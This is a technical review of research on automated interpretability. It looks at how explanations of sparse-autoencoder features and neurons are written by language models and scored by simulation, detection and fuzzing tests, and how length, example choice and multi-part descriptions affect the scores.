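Two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, each described every feature from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The study used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth test called purity. For purity, the scorer rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The test leaves out texts rated 1 and measures how consistently the feature activates more strongly on texts rated 2 than on texts rated 0.

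The standard prompt asks for a "specific and concise" description of one or two sentences. For the word-limit test, the researchers changed the final instruction to "Answer in at most 10 words" because GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer descriptions than Gemini Flash. They wanted to know whether length was distorting the comparison between the two.

Without the limit, the wordier explainer had only a small advantage. Its mean simulation score was 0.753 on Pythia and 0.709 on Apertus, compared with 0.740 and 0.672 for Gemini Flash. Its detection score was 0.006 lower than Gemini Flash's on Pythia and 0.006 higher on Apertus. The two explainers differ in more than description length, so the difference in simulation scores may have another cause.

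With the word limit, simulation and detection scores fell for both explainers on Apertus but barely changed on Pythia. Fuzzing scores changed little on either model. The results appear in a chart without printed figures, so the size of the decline is unclear. The paper's text reports a decline in detection scores on Apertus, but the chart's caption describes the effect on detection as minimal.

The paper's compute tables list two runs of the explainer comparison, labelled w=5 and w=10. The w=10 run must be the ten-word condition. The w=5 run looks like a five-word limit, but the paper reports no scores for one and its printed prompts don't include one. The tables also have no separate entry for the run without a limit, so "w=5" could be a mislabelled standard run. Either way, the paper doesn't show how limits below ten words affect scores.

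The decline on Apertus is consistent with the view that detail helps. Apertus is a much larger model and its SAE has four times as many features, so its features might be more specific and need more words. But the decline can't be attributed to length alone, because a shorter limit can change a description in several ways that the experiment doesn't separate. The explainer might drop an empty phrase, a narrowing clause or a widening clause, or replace a list with a single broader term.

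The lack of change on Pythia is also ambiguous, because the limit may not have shortened many descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues print 31 example descriptions from their other experiments, and 30 of them have fewer than ten words as printed. About a third break off mid-phrase, so the complete versions were probably longer. If the standard prompt often produced eight or twelve words anyway, a ten-word limit would be a weak test of how detail affects scores.

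Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the effect on fuzzing is small because fuzzing may be less sensitive to detail than the other tests. The effect may also be small because fuzzing scores were already close to chance under the standard prompt, averaging about 0.55 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus. If the full description barely helps the scorer, removing half of it can't lower the score much.

Some test sets also make the description matter less than it should. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts, then trained another without any descriptions. The second reached 83% of the first's score. On data like this, even much better descriptions might raise scores only slightly.

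### Rewording without a change of meaning

A word limit changes both the wording and the content of a description. To isolate the effect of wording, van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash write three paraphrases of each description, telling it to keep exactly the same meaning and change only the vocabulary and sentence structure. They then scored the original and its paraphrases on the same texts.

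The table shows how stable the scores were, measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfectly stable and values under 0.5 are poor. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which the researchers redrew the example texts.

| Test | Reworded, Pythia | Reworded, Apertus | New texts, Pythia | New texts, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
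| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Purity | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

For simulation and detection, wording makes little difference as long as the meaning and the test texts stay the same. This suggests that scores on these two tests depend mainly on content, which helps when studying the effect of length. The same model wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring, so it might have found its own rewordings unusually easy to recognise. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, stability was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

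Rewording can still shift the mean score a little. On Pythia, the original descriptions had a mean simulation score of 0.670, while the three sets of paraphrases scored between 0.634 and 0.649. On Apertus, the originals scored 0.492 and the paraphrases between 0.482 and 0.501. A word limit that lowered the mean simulation score by 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary rewording. Mean detection scores moved by 0.011 at most, so a smaller effect would be visible in detection scores.

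Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning, and advise against relying on it alone. Alternatively, the scorer may have been mostly guessing. The fuzzing scores in the paper's examples move in steps of 0.05, as they would with 20 yes-or-no answers. Guessing on 20 questions would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.11, close to the 0.09 to 0.11 observed in the paraphrase experiment.

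The problem may therefore lie in this version of the test rather than in fuzzing generally. Paulo and colleagues used different models and a different scorer, and their median fuzzing score was 0.76, far enough above chance for real differences between descriptions to show. The paraphrase test is worth repeating with their setup before giving up on fuzzing as a way to compare descriptions.

The paraphrase experiment controls for meaning but not length, since its instructions don't set a word count for each paraphrase. Writing each description in 10, 20 and 40 words with the same meaning, then scoring every version on the same texts, would isolate the effect of length. Any consistent difference in scores would have to come from the number of words or how the scorer reads them, rather than from added information.

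### How large an effect has to be

The choice of example texts caused much more variation than wording did, as the last two columns of the table show. For each feature, van der Ben and colleagues made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 on which it activated most strongly. Each draw led to a new description and a new set of scores.

Pythia feature 2208 responds to algebra. Its five descriptions are nearly identical, yet its simulation scores range from −0.18 to 0.73. Three of the descriptions have exactly the same wording, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but score 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the wording is the same, van der Ben and colleagues attribute these differences to the test texts. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time.

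It would be natural to put this down to bad luck with a single feature, but the averages over all features also change from draw to draw:

| Draw | Mean simulation, Pythia | Mean simulation, Apertus | Feature 2208 (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

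The Pythia averages vary even though they cover 239 features, enough that chance differences between individual features should mostly cancel out. The two models' averages also rise and fall together, although the models and features are different. This suggests that the draws had something in common, perhaps the random seed or the way the code selected and ordered the test texts. Mean detection scores were steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia.

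Much of the swing in feature 2208's score is therefore part of a shift that affected most features. That is less alarming as evidence about individual features, but it's a serious problem for comparisons between runs. If researchers scored short descriptions on the third draw and long ones on the fifth, the short ones would appear to score 0.65 higher on Pythia, whatever the descriptions contained, and testing more features wouldn't correct this.

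The simulation prompt may explain some of the instability. Bills and colleagues designed simulation as a token-level test, and Van der Ben and colleagues describe it that way. But in the prompt they print, the scorer gives one number for how strongly the feature would activate on the whole text. If the scores came from that prompt, each correlation was computed from a handful of texts rather than hundreds of tokens. With 20 texts, the number used for detection, a description with no predictive value would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance.

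Details that help the scorer find the right token, such as "the word after a negation", matter much less when it rates whole texts. The test is then closer to detection with a graded answer, so the decline on Apertus in the word-limit test may be weak evidence of how length affects token-level simulation.

Scoring both descriptions on the same texts removes most of these problems. The paraphrase experiment gives a rough estimate of the remaining noise. On Pythia, simulation scores had a standard deviation of about 0.31, and 14% of the variance did not come from lasting differences between features. Repeated scores of one feature would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.12 (0.31 × √0.14), and the difference between two such scores would have one of about 0.16.

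By that estimate, a longer description of a single feature would have to score about 0.33 higher on simulation to stand out from the noise at a threshold of two standard deviations. For an average over 100 features, a difference of about 0.03 would be enough. An effect of that size is plausible, since Lee and colleagues gained 0.04 with GPT-3.5 by making the prompt easier to read.

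## Whether the detail is true of the feature

Most of the detail in a description comes from the small sample of activating texts given to the explainer, so the description can present a coincidence in that sample as a general property of the feature. A word limit doesn't solve this, since it can remove true details as easily as false ones.

### How false details get in

In the earlier example, 90% of the texts that activate the feature are recipes. If the explainer is given ten of the activating texts, drawn at random, the chance that all ten are recipes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and "in recipes" would then look like a rule. With 40 texts, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

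Showing the explainer more texts helps a little. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, and the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76. With 60 examples, both were 0.01 lower than with 40. The scores could have risen because fewer coincidences among the examples ended up in the descriptions, but van der Ben and colleagues suggest that extra examples may make descriptions more general rather than more accurate.

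A larger sample doesn't help if all the texts are of one kind. If a feature activates in 10,000 texts, the 40 with the strongest activations are the top 0.4%. Those 40 could all be recipes even if only half of the 10,000 are, because recipes might activate the feature most strongly.

Even so, *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that most earlier work concentrates on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Its method, which describes features partly by tracing what caused them to activate, samples texts across the whole range of activation strengths. Because most activations are weak, it gives extra weight to the strong ones, which a plain random sample would mostly miss.

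### Comparing ways to choose the texts

In 2024, EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the explainer's example texts, including taking the top 10, 20 or 40 activating texts and drawing at random from all activating texts. For GPT-2 features, descriptions based on the top texts were narrower and scored lower. EleutherAI found this unsurprising because the test texts came from the whole range, and scores should be higher when the explainer's examples resemble the test texts.

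Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the descriptions, using the usual test set with ten activating texts from each decile of activation strength. The table also includes their embedding score, which is the AUC obtained when a small model ranks the test texts by similarity to the description.

| Texts shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing | Median detection | Median embedding |
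|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread evenly over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The first two methods give similar results, probably because they select similar texts. Each decile contains a tenth of the activating texts, so a random sample of 40 already has about four from each decile.

Descriptions based on the strongest texts had a higher true-negative rate but lower sensitivity. The median detection score is only 0.02 lower because these effects partly cancel out, so the difference in scores understates how much the narrow descriptions differ from the broad ones.

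The narrow descriptions scored highest on the embedding test, which may be because the test only requires ranking texts. A description of leftovers is closer to any text about food than to a text about tax law, so a text about breakfast can still rank fairly high. A detection scorer has to answer yes or no, and might reject the breakfast text because it doesn't mention leftovers. If so, overly narrow details lower scores most when the scorer treats them as strict conditions. But the differences in embedding scores are small, and the test uses a different kind of model.

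The narrow descriptions were often shorter too, so their lower scores could come from either narrowness or length. Paulo and colleagues don't report average word counts for the three methods.

### Weaker activations

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, accuracy fell in the weaker deciles whichever texts the explainer had seen, but it fell fastest for descriptions based on the strongest texts. A description that fits none of the texts in one decile scores 0.05 lower on detection.

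Whether this is a problem depends on whether weak activations reflect the feature's concept. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested that they tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs. If weak activations are mostly noise, a narrow description could describe the concept better despite its lower score.

Paulo and Belrose provide some evidence on this from their test without descriptions, in which a judge has to find the one text out of five that doesn't activate the feature. The four activating texts in each question came from a single decile. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest. Human judges were right 78% of the time on the strongest deciles, compared with 65% overall. The judges saw no descriptions, so poor wording can't have caused the lower accuracy on weaker deciles. Some of the drop in detection and fuzzing scores therefore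 probably comes from the features themselves.

Even in the weakest decile, accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% in every decile. Weakly activating texts therefore usually have something recognisable in common, and a description that leaves them out misses part of the feature's behaviour.

Texts that activate a feature weakly may not have the same things in common as the texts that activate it most strongly. In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If strong and weak texts looked alike, the judge would find the odd one out about 20% of the time by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it came from the weakest decile and the other four came from the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when it came from the strongest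 decile and the other four came from the weakest.

One explanation is that the strongest texts closely resemble each other, so a weak text stands out among them, while the weak texts vary too much for a strong one to stand out. An explainer given only the strongest texts would then find many shared details that don't apply to weaker ones.

### The "buffer" and "food" features

Paulo and colleagues give two examples that support opposite conclusions. For each feature, they compare a description based on the texts that activate it most strongly with one based on texts from the whole range of activation strengths.

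| Feature | Texts shown | Main content of the description | Words | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | strongest | something that separates or protects | 32 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | whole range | separation, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 29 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | strongest | food, often leftovers | 38 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | whole range | words near prepositions, articles and words for quantity | 22 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

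The narrow "buffer" description defines the word and then uses 15 words to list contexts where it is "often used", such as chemical reactions and data processing. The list doesn't rule anything out. The broader description adds "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*. These have nothing to do with separation, so the feature may simply respond to the letters "buff" and activate most strongly on "buffer".

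On a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, a description must match at least 86 of the activating texts to score 0.93 on detection. The narrow description could get its score of 0.74 by matching only 48 of them and none of the non-activating texts. Random texts rarely mention buffers, so it probably matched almost none of those and missed about half of the activating texts. Its definition fit only the strongest texts, not the full range that activates the feature.

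The two descriptions differ in length by only three words, and the shorter one scored higher, so content must explain the gap. But with lengths so similar, the comparison can't show how adding or removing words would affect the score. A six-word description such as "the letters 'buff', including in 'Buffy'" might score as well as the 29-word one, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

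Sampling the whole range can produce a poor description, as it did for the "food" feature. The explainer apparently couldn't find a common subject, so it described grammar instead. Nearly every English text contains prepositions and articles, so the description was little help to the scorer and scored close to chance.

The subject was clear from the strongest texts. The description based on them got a detection score of 0.89, so the scorer must have accepted at least 78 of the 100 activating texts. The description's main condition therefore also holds for many weaker activations. That condition is in the first nine words, "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved". The other 29 words mention things such as leftovers, eating and storage, mostly as things that "often" or "sometimes" appear. These words may have helped the scorer recognise relevant texts, or they may have made no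 difference.

In this case the longer description scored much higher, but it also had a different subject. Replacing "prepositions" with "food" would probably have raised the score at any length. A test of length would need to keep the subject the same, for instance by scoring the first nine words alone and then the full 38.

Two features are also too few to support general conclusions. The differences in score between these particular descriptions are probably real, because they are larger than 0.07, and the random choice of 200 test texts would rarely move a detection score by more than about that much. But another random sample of "buffer" texts might not have included *Buffy*, and another sample of "food" texts might have made the subject obvious.

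### Examples that are too similar

A more recent experiment tests the effect of the example texts across many more features. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible, then tested whether these texts were good examples to give an explainer.

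Claude Sonnet 5 described each of 512 SAE features of Qwen3.6-27B from either 16 generated texts or the 16 strongest texts from a web corpus. It then scored all the descriptions on the same test texts. The generated texts were less varied, with an estimated 2.2 distinct texts in a set of eight, compared with 2.9 for the corpus texts.

| | From generated texts | From corpus texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.71 |
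| True-negative rate | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Detection score | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing score | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The descriptions from generated texts were more specific, but they lost far more sensitivity than they gained in true-negative rate. Weak activations don't fully explain the loss. De Schamphelaere and colleagues divided the activating texts into four bands by activation strength, and sensitivity was lower by 0.27 in the weakest band and by 0.29 in the strongest. The extra conditions therefore didn't hold even for many texts that activated the feature strongly.

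One of their examples is a feature for reports of scientific discoveries. The generated texts all closely followed one template, in which an analysis identifies dozens of known compounds. The explainer described that template in about 30 words, and the description scored 0.62 on detection. When given the corpus texts, the explainer wrote a longer and broader description, which used about 50 words to cover research findings in general and list verbs such as "found" and "revealed". That description scored 0.88.

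In their other example, the description with the stranger details scored higher on detection. It covered "perpetuate" and related words such as "propagate", in contexts "such as earthquakes or curses continuing across generations", and scored 0.88, against 0.72 for a description that linked "perpetuate" to stereotypes and inequality. The scorer may have treated earthquakes and curses as only examples, or including "propagate" may have helped. Some of the gap could be due to chance, because the researchers chose this feature from among those where generated texts did best, and each score is based on only about 40 test texts.

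Choosing a more varied set of 16 from the 64 texts generated for each feature raised the detection score only from 0.68 to 0.69. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 may illustrate the same aspect of the feature, in which case no selection from them would be varied enough.

Lack of variety may not be the only cause of the drop in sensitivity. The corpus descriptions had an advantage because the test texts also came from a corpus. The explainer also read more text per feature with corpus examples, about 1,021 tokens compared with 545. Still, the size of the drop suggests that similar examples are a serious source of false conditions. Even the corpus descriptions matched only 37% of texts in the weakest band, which is consistent with the problems of using only the strongest texts.

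### Similar texts that don't activate the feature

A description can also fail in the opposite way, when every detail is true of the activating texts but the feature stays inactive on other texts with the same details. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* investigates how often this happens, using "feature sensitivity", the share of new texts similar to the activating ones on which a feature activates. This is a property of the feature, unlike the sensitivity in the detection score, which is a property of the description.

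For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short activating texts, including the ten strongest. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same characteristics, without seeing any description of the feature. The feature sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activated the feature.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 (just under 2% of the 1,347) that activated on no more than a fifth. Most high-scoring features therefore activated on similar texts, but a minority often failed to.

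The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared some of them with real activating texts without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate their target feature as indistinguishable from that feature's real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Poor imitation therefore explains few of the failures.

This matters for detail drawn from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, because those made up two-thirds of the examples that GPT-4.1-mini imitated. For the features that failed, the model could reproduce what the examples had in common and still leave out whatever made the feature activate. An explainer reading the same examples would probably miss it too. Adding more of the visible details wouldn't fix the description, since the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote already had them.

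The 6% figure may be too low for features in general, because the study probably left out many that depend on a wider context. It included a feature only if at least 90% of its example texts still activated it after being cut to about 20 tokens. This excluded 51% of features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million, although some may have failed the test because cutting the texts disturbed their activations in other ways.

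Explainers usually read short excerpts too, so they could miss the same conditions. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on longer contexts. Changing the excerpt length made little difference to their scores, but a test with random negatives would rarely reveal that a description lacked such a condition.

Larger SAEs may make true details harder to find. Even after the exclusions, average feature sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The researchers found the same trend when they adjusted for how often features activate.

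Descriptions may also leave out useful detail. In preliminary experiments for the same study, adding machine-written descriptions to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. If so, the descriptions omitted information from the example texts that more detailed ones might have preserved.

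## Descriptions with several clauses

An explainer can read good examples and still write a poor description if the feature responds to several unrelated things. Several research groups have therefore replaced the single phrase with a description made of several parts. Neuron descriptions written this way often score higher. The evidence is much weaker for SAE features. In both cases, some of the improvement probably comes from the extra searching these methods do.

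### Features with more than one meaning

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a polysemantic neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based only on its strongest activations leave out the animals.

Unless the meanings happen to share a category, a single phrase has to leave some of them out or cover too much. Suppose 60% of the images that activate the neuron show snow and 40% show dogs. With invented but plausible error rates on random negatives, four descriptions would score as follows:

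| Description | Sensitivity | True-negative rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| dogs | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| outdoor scenes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| snow or dogs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The description "snow" is incomplete and "outdoor scenes" is far too broad, but both get the same score. Only the version with a clause that broadens the description scores well.

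If a feature has *K* equally common meanings and its description covers only one, with no false positives, the description's detection score is ½ × (1/K + 1). That gives 0.75 for two meanings and 0.60 for five. Omitting a rare meaning lowers the score much less, so adding a clause for one may not raise the score much, even if the feature is polysemantic.

Neurons in language models often seem to have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer, although the count also depends on how the method groups similar concepts. SAEs are supposed to separate these concepts, so descriptions of their features should need fewer clauses. But when an SAE feature has two meanings, Delphi's ban on listing possible interpretations discourages the explainer from naming both.

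### Sums of concepts in image models

Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2 × snow + 1 × dog". To predict the neuron's activation on an image, they use a vision model to estimate the probability that each concept is present, multiply each probability by the concept's weight, and add the results. The score is a correlation, as in simulation, but with one prediction per image instead of one per token.

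They wanted descriptions to cover the whole range of activations because the strongest ones contributed little to a neuron's total effect. When they set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and measured the change in predictions, the 0.2% of images with the strongest activations accounted for only about 1.5% of the neuron's effect.

To choose the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for deciding when to stop and 20% for the final score. At each step the program tries ten candidate concepts and adds the most helpful one if it raises the correlation on the 10% set by more than 0.02. It stops when no candidate does, or when the description has ten concepts.

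Here are the scores for neurons near the end of five image models. The older methods each give a neuron a single description.

| Model | Best older method | Weighted sum | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Much of the gain could come from choosing better concepts rather than adding more of them. In the last row, the ViT-L/32 descriptions have only 1.5 concepts on average, yet they score four times as high as the older ones, and half a concept more is unlikely to explain that. The weighted sum may choose better concepts because it is fitted to the whole range of activations, while the older method in that row chooses its description from the 100 images with the strongest activations.

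The new method's scores were also somewhat inflated because the scorer came from the same family of vision models as the model that helped choose the concepts. With a scorer from a different family, the new method's ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above the 0.17 that the best older method got with that scorer.

A variant with fixed-length descriptions better tests how the number of concepts affects scores. For the same ResNet-50 neurons, descriptions with four concepts scored 0.355 and descriptions with five scored 0.377. When human labels replaced the vision model's estimates during fitting, the scores were 0.296 and 0.314. The fifth concept therefore added about 0.02 in both cases. The earlier ones probably added more, since the method ranks concepts by weight.

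Neurons with one clear meaning get short descriptions, and so do neurons that no concept fits, because nothing passes the 0.02 test. Oikarinen and Weng think the ViT neurons include many of both kinds. Delphi's explainer may instead write more when it can't find a pattern. A correlation between length and score across different features therefore partly reflects what makes each pipeline stop adding words.

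These results come from a setting that favours descriptions with several parts, because the vision model evaluates one concept at a time and simple arithmetic combines the results. A language model has to read all the clauses together and may misapply a long description.

### Five descriptions for one feature

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. For each feature, they collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of its activations and use a small model to sort them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and writes a short description of what they share, so each feature gets five separate descriptions instead of one long sentence.

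Their test is the reverse of detection. Gemini writes ten texts that fit a description, and the researchers measure how strongly the feature activates on them. The score is the AUC for separating these texts from random ones by the feature's activation.

Kopf and colleagues tested 60 features in each of four models. For GPT-2 XL, they compared their descriptions with OpenAI's, and for the other three models, with single descriptions from a method that also considers a feature's effect on the model's output.

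| Features | Best of the five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five descriptions scores much higher than the single description, but the five do not on average. The advantage therefore depends on choosing the best description after seeing the scores.

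A control experiment gives some idea of how much choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score. Kopf and colleagues randomly reassigned the GPT-2 XL descriptions, so that each neuron had five that belonged to other neurons. These averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of each five averaged 0.65, slightly above the score for OpenAI's real descriptions. The correct descriptions reached 0.85, so they clearly contain real information. But a fair comparison would also give the single-description method five attempts and keep its best.

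A more basic limitation is that the test scores each description separately, so it doesn't measure whether the five together cover everything that activates the feature. For the snow-and-dogs neuron, "snow" alone could get a perfect score, because every new example would show snow. A detection test would penalise that description for omitting dogs, so it would be more informative to join the five descriptions with "or" and run a detection test on the result.

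SAE features show no clear benefit from having several descriptions, even when only the best of the five is counted. One reason may be that they have fewer meanings to separate. Kopf and colleagues measured how similar each feature's five descriptions were, and Gemma SAE features had the most similar descriptions in every layer they studied. The method always makes five clusters, so a feature with one meaning gets the same description several times. In one example, nearly all the machine-written descriptions mention units of time.

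The test might also be poorly suited to SAE features. As printed, the AUC formula gives no credit when two texts have equal activation. SAE features are often inactive on both texts, and if the code follows the formula, these ties would lower the score. This could explain why the average for Gemma was below 0.5.

Weak activations were also hard to describe. When Kopf and colleagues used excerpts from the bottom quarter of each GPT-2 XL neuron's activation range, the average score was 0.53, about the same as for reassigned descriptions. A second meaning that appears mainly at low activations, like the dogs, may be hard to find by clustering texts.

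### Separating structure from search

Methods that write descriptions in parts usually also put more work into each feature, such as reading more texts, writing more drafts, or revising drafts after testing them. Kopf and colleagues' method takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end GPU, or 17 years of GPU time for a million features. A single phrase might also score higher if an explainer worked on it for nine minutes.

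Ma and colleagues argue that descriptions of SAE features tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They propose a structured format in which each description has several components, and they use a tree-based explainer to refine the description over repeated rounds. Tree searches generally branch from one draft into several revisions and continue from the promising ones, so they try many more descriptions than a single pass does.

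Similarity-based close negatives are especially useful for testing a description with several parts joined by "or", because each part adds its own false positives. If each of five parts wrongly matches 1% of random texts, and their errors are independent, the whole description matches about 5% of them, which lowers the detection score by only about 0.02. If each part wrongly matches 10% of close negatives, the whole description matches 41% of them, which lowers the score by about 0.20.

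Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer improve description quality, and that their close negatives expose biases in existing methods. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from dividing descriptions into components and how much from trying more drafts. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare a single-phrase description of each feature with a multi-part one, both before and after the same amount of revision.

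Liu and colleagues provide half of this comparison for neurons. Their explainer first writes a broad draft that includes every plausible cue. Another model splits the draft into single conditions, and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. Each group becomes a separate description, which a language model revises several times using the earlier versions and their scores.

Liu and colleagues scored the descriptions by correlation, with and without the revisions. The number of concepts stayed the same, so any gain had to come from the search. These are the results for an early layer of each model:

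| Model | Concepts per neuron | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.48 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.29 | 0.489 | 0.589 |

Other layers showed similar gains, between about 0.05 and 0.10 overall. On a small sample of Llama neurons, scores improved little after five rounds. Revision alone can therefore produce a gain several times larger than the 0.02 from a fifth concept in ResNet-50, although the two experiments are too different for a close comparison. Researchers who compare a revised multi-part description with an unrevised phrase could easily mistake the gain from revision for an effect of structure.

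Some of the gain from revision may not be real either. The revising model is given each draft's score, and if the final scores come from the same texts, a draft that scored well on them by chance will look better than it is. If the scores were as noisy as in van der Ben and colleagues' paraphrase experiment, the best of six equally good drafts would score about 0.15 above their average by chance. The noise in this experiment could be much smaller. Scoring the original and final descriptions on new texts would show how much of the gain is real.

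The evidence on search is less encouraging for SAE features. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, researchers manually checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from a Gemma 2 SAE and found problems with 38% of them, including some that were too broad or too narrow. They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses and refine its descriptions, but its scores only matched Delphi's. Either the agent didn't fix many of the problems or the scores didn't reflect the improvements.

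*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses an agent to describe SAE features. The agent writes several descriptions of each feature, designs experiments to test them, and then refines them. Like the method of Ma and colleagues, SAGE changes both the structure of the descriptions and the search for them, so comparing it with a single-pass explainer can't separate their effects.

### OpenAI's rewritten descriptions

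Revising descriptions after a test goes back to the original work on GPT-2. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a description, checked how the neuron activated on them, and had the description revised based on the results, which raised scores.

The rise doesn't show what kind of revision worked. Take the description "the word 'stop'", and suppose the neuron stays inactive on "the bus stop moved". GPT-4 could respond in several ways:

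- It could add an exclusion: "the word 'stop', but not in 'bus stop'".
- It could add a condition: "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".
- It could replace the idea: "requests and refusals to stop doing something".

Any of these could raise the score, but replacing the idea doesn't necessarily make the description longer or add clauses. The list of contributions in the paper by Bills and colleagues credits one researcher with first noticing that descriptions were overly broad. It also mentions work on "negative finding" for the revisions, which probably means looking for texts on which a neuron stays inactive. This hints that the revisions were more likely to add exclusions or conditions, which narrow a broad description, though some could have been complete rewrites.

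Comparing sensitivity before and after each rewrite would identify many of the cases in which GPT-4 widened or replaced the idea rather than just adding an exclusion. An exclusion can't raise sensitivity if the scorer applies it correctly, so if sensitivity rises, the new description must include something that the old one left out.

Counterexamples are probably better at correcting broad descriptions than at finding missing meanings. To test "snow", a model can easily generate different snowy scenes and check whether the neuron responds to all of them, but the description gives no reason to try a picture of a dog. Clustering the activating texts finds the second meaning more directly, provided the sample includes it.

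### Lists that fit any feature

A serious objection to long descriptions is that one with enough alternatives could fit almost any feature by listing whatever appeared in its example texts, without identifying anything those texts have in common.

Some of the descriptions that Kopf and colleagues print list several subjects. One, for a GPT-2 XL neuron, names 11, including golf rules, summer camps and international summits. Another includes the health benefits of avocado, reptile parasites and teriyaki chicken wings. The researchers prompted Gemini to find overarching concepts and not to list the highlighted words, but it seems to have listed the subjects of the excerpts instead.

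The usual reply is that the scorer tests the description on new texts. If a feature has nothing to do with chicken wings, a clause about them will almost never match another activating text, so it adds almost nothing to sensitivity. Oikarinen and Weng apply this check twice. They require a concept to improve predictions on images that weren't used for fitting, and they compute the final score on a third set of images. A longer description therefore gets no credit for memorising its examples.

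This protection is weaker if the test texts overlap with the texts the explainer was given. Chen found such overlap in Delphi, and it could earn a list some credit for repeating what was in those texts. Repeatedly revising a description causes a similar problem when every draft is scored on the same texts.

A description that lists loosely related subjects can score above chance even on completely new texts. Suppose it names ten common topics, and each covers 4% of the activating texts but only 1% of random ones. If the topics don't overlap, sensitivity is 0.40 and the true-negative rate is 0.90, so the detection score is 0.65. The score would be about the same on any new random sample because the association is real. But the list still wouldn't explain what makes the feature activate, and it might fit many other features just as well. Close negatives are a better test of such a list. If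 it also accepted 40% of them, its score would fall to 0.50, the same as guessing.

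## Whether the scorer can use the detail

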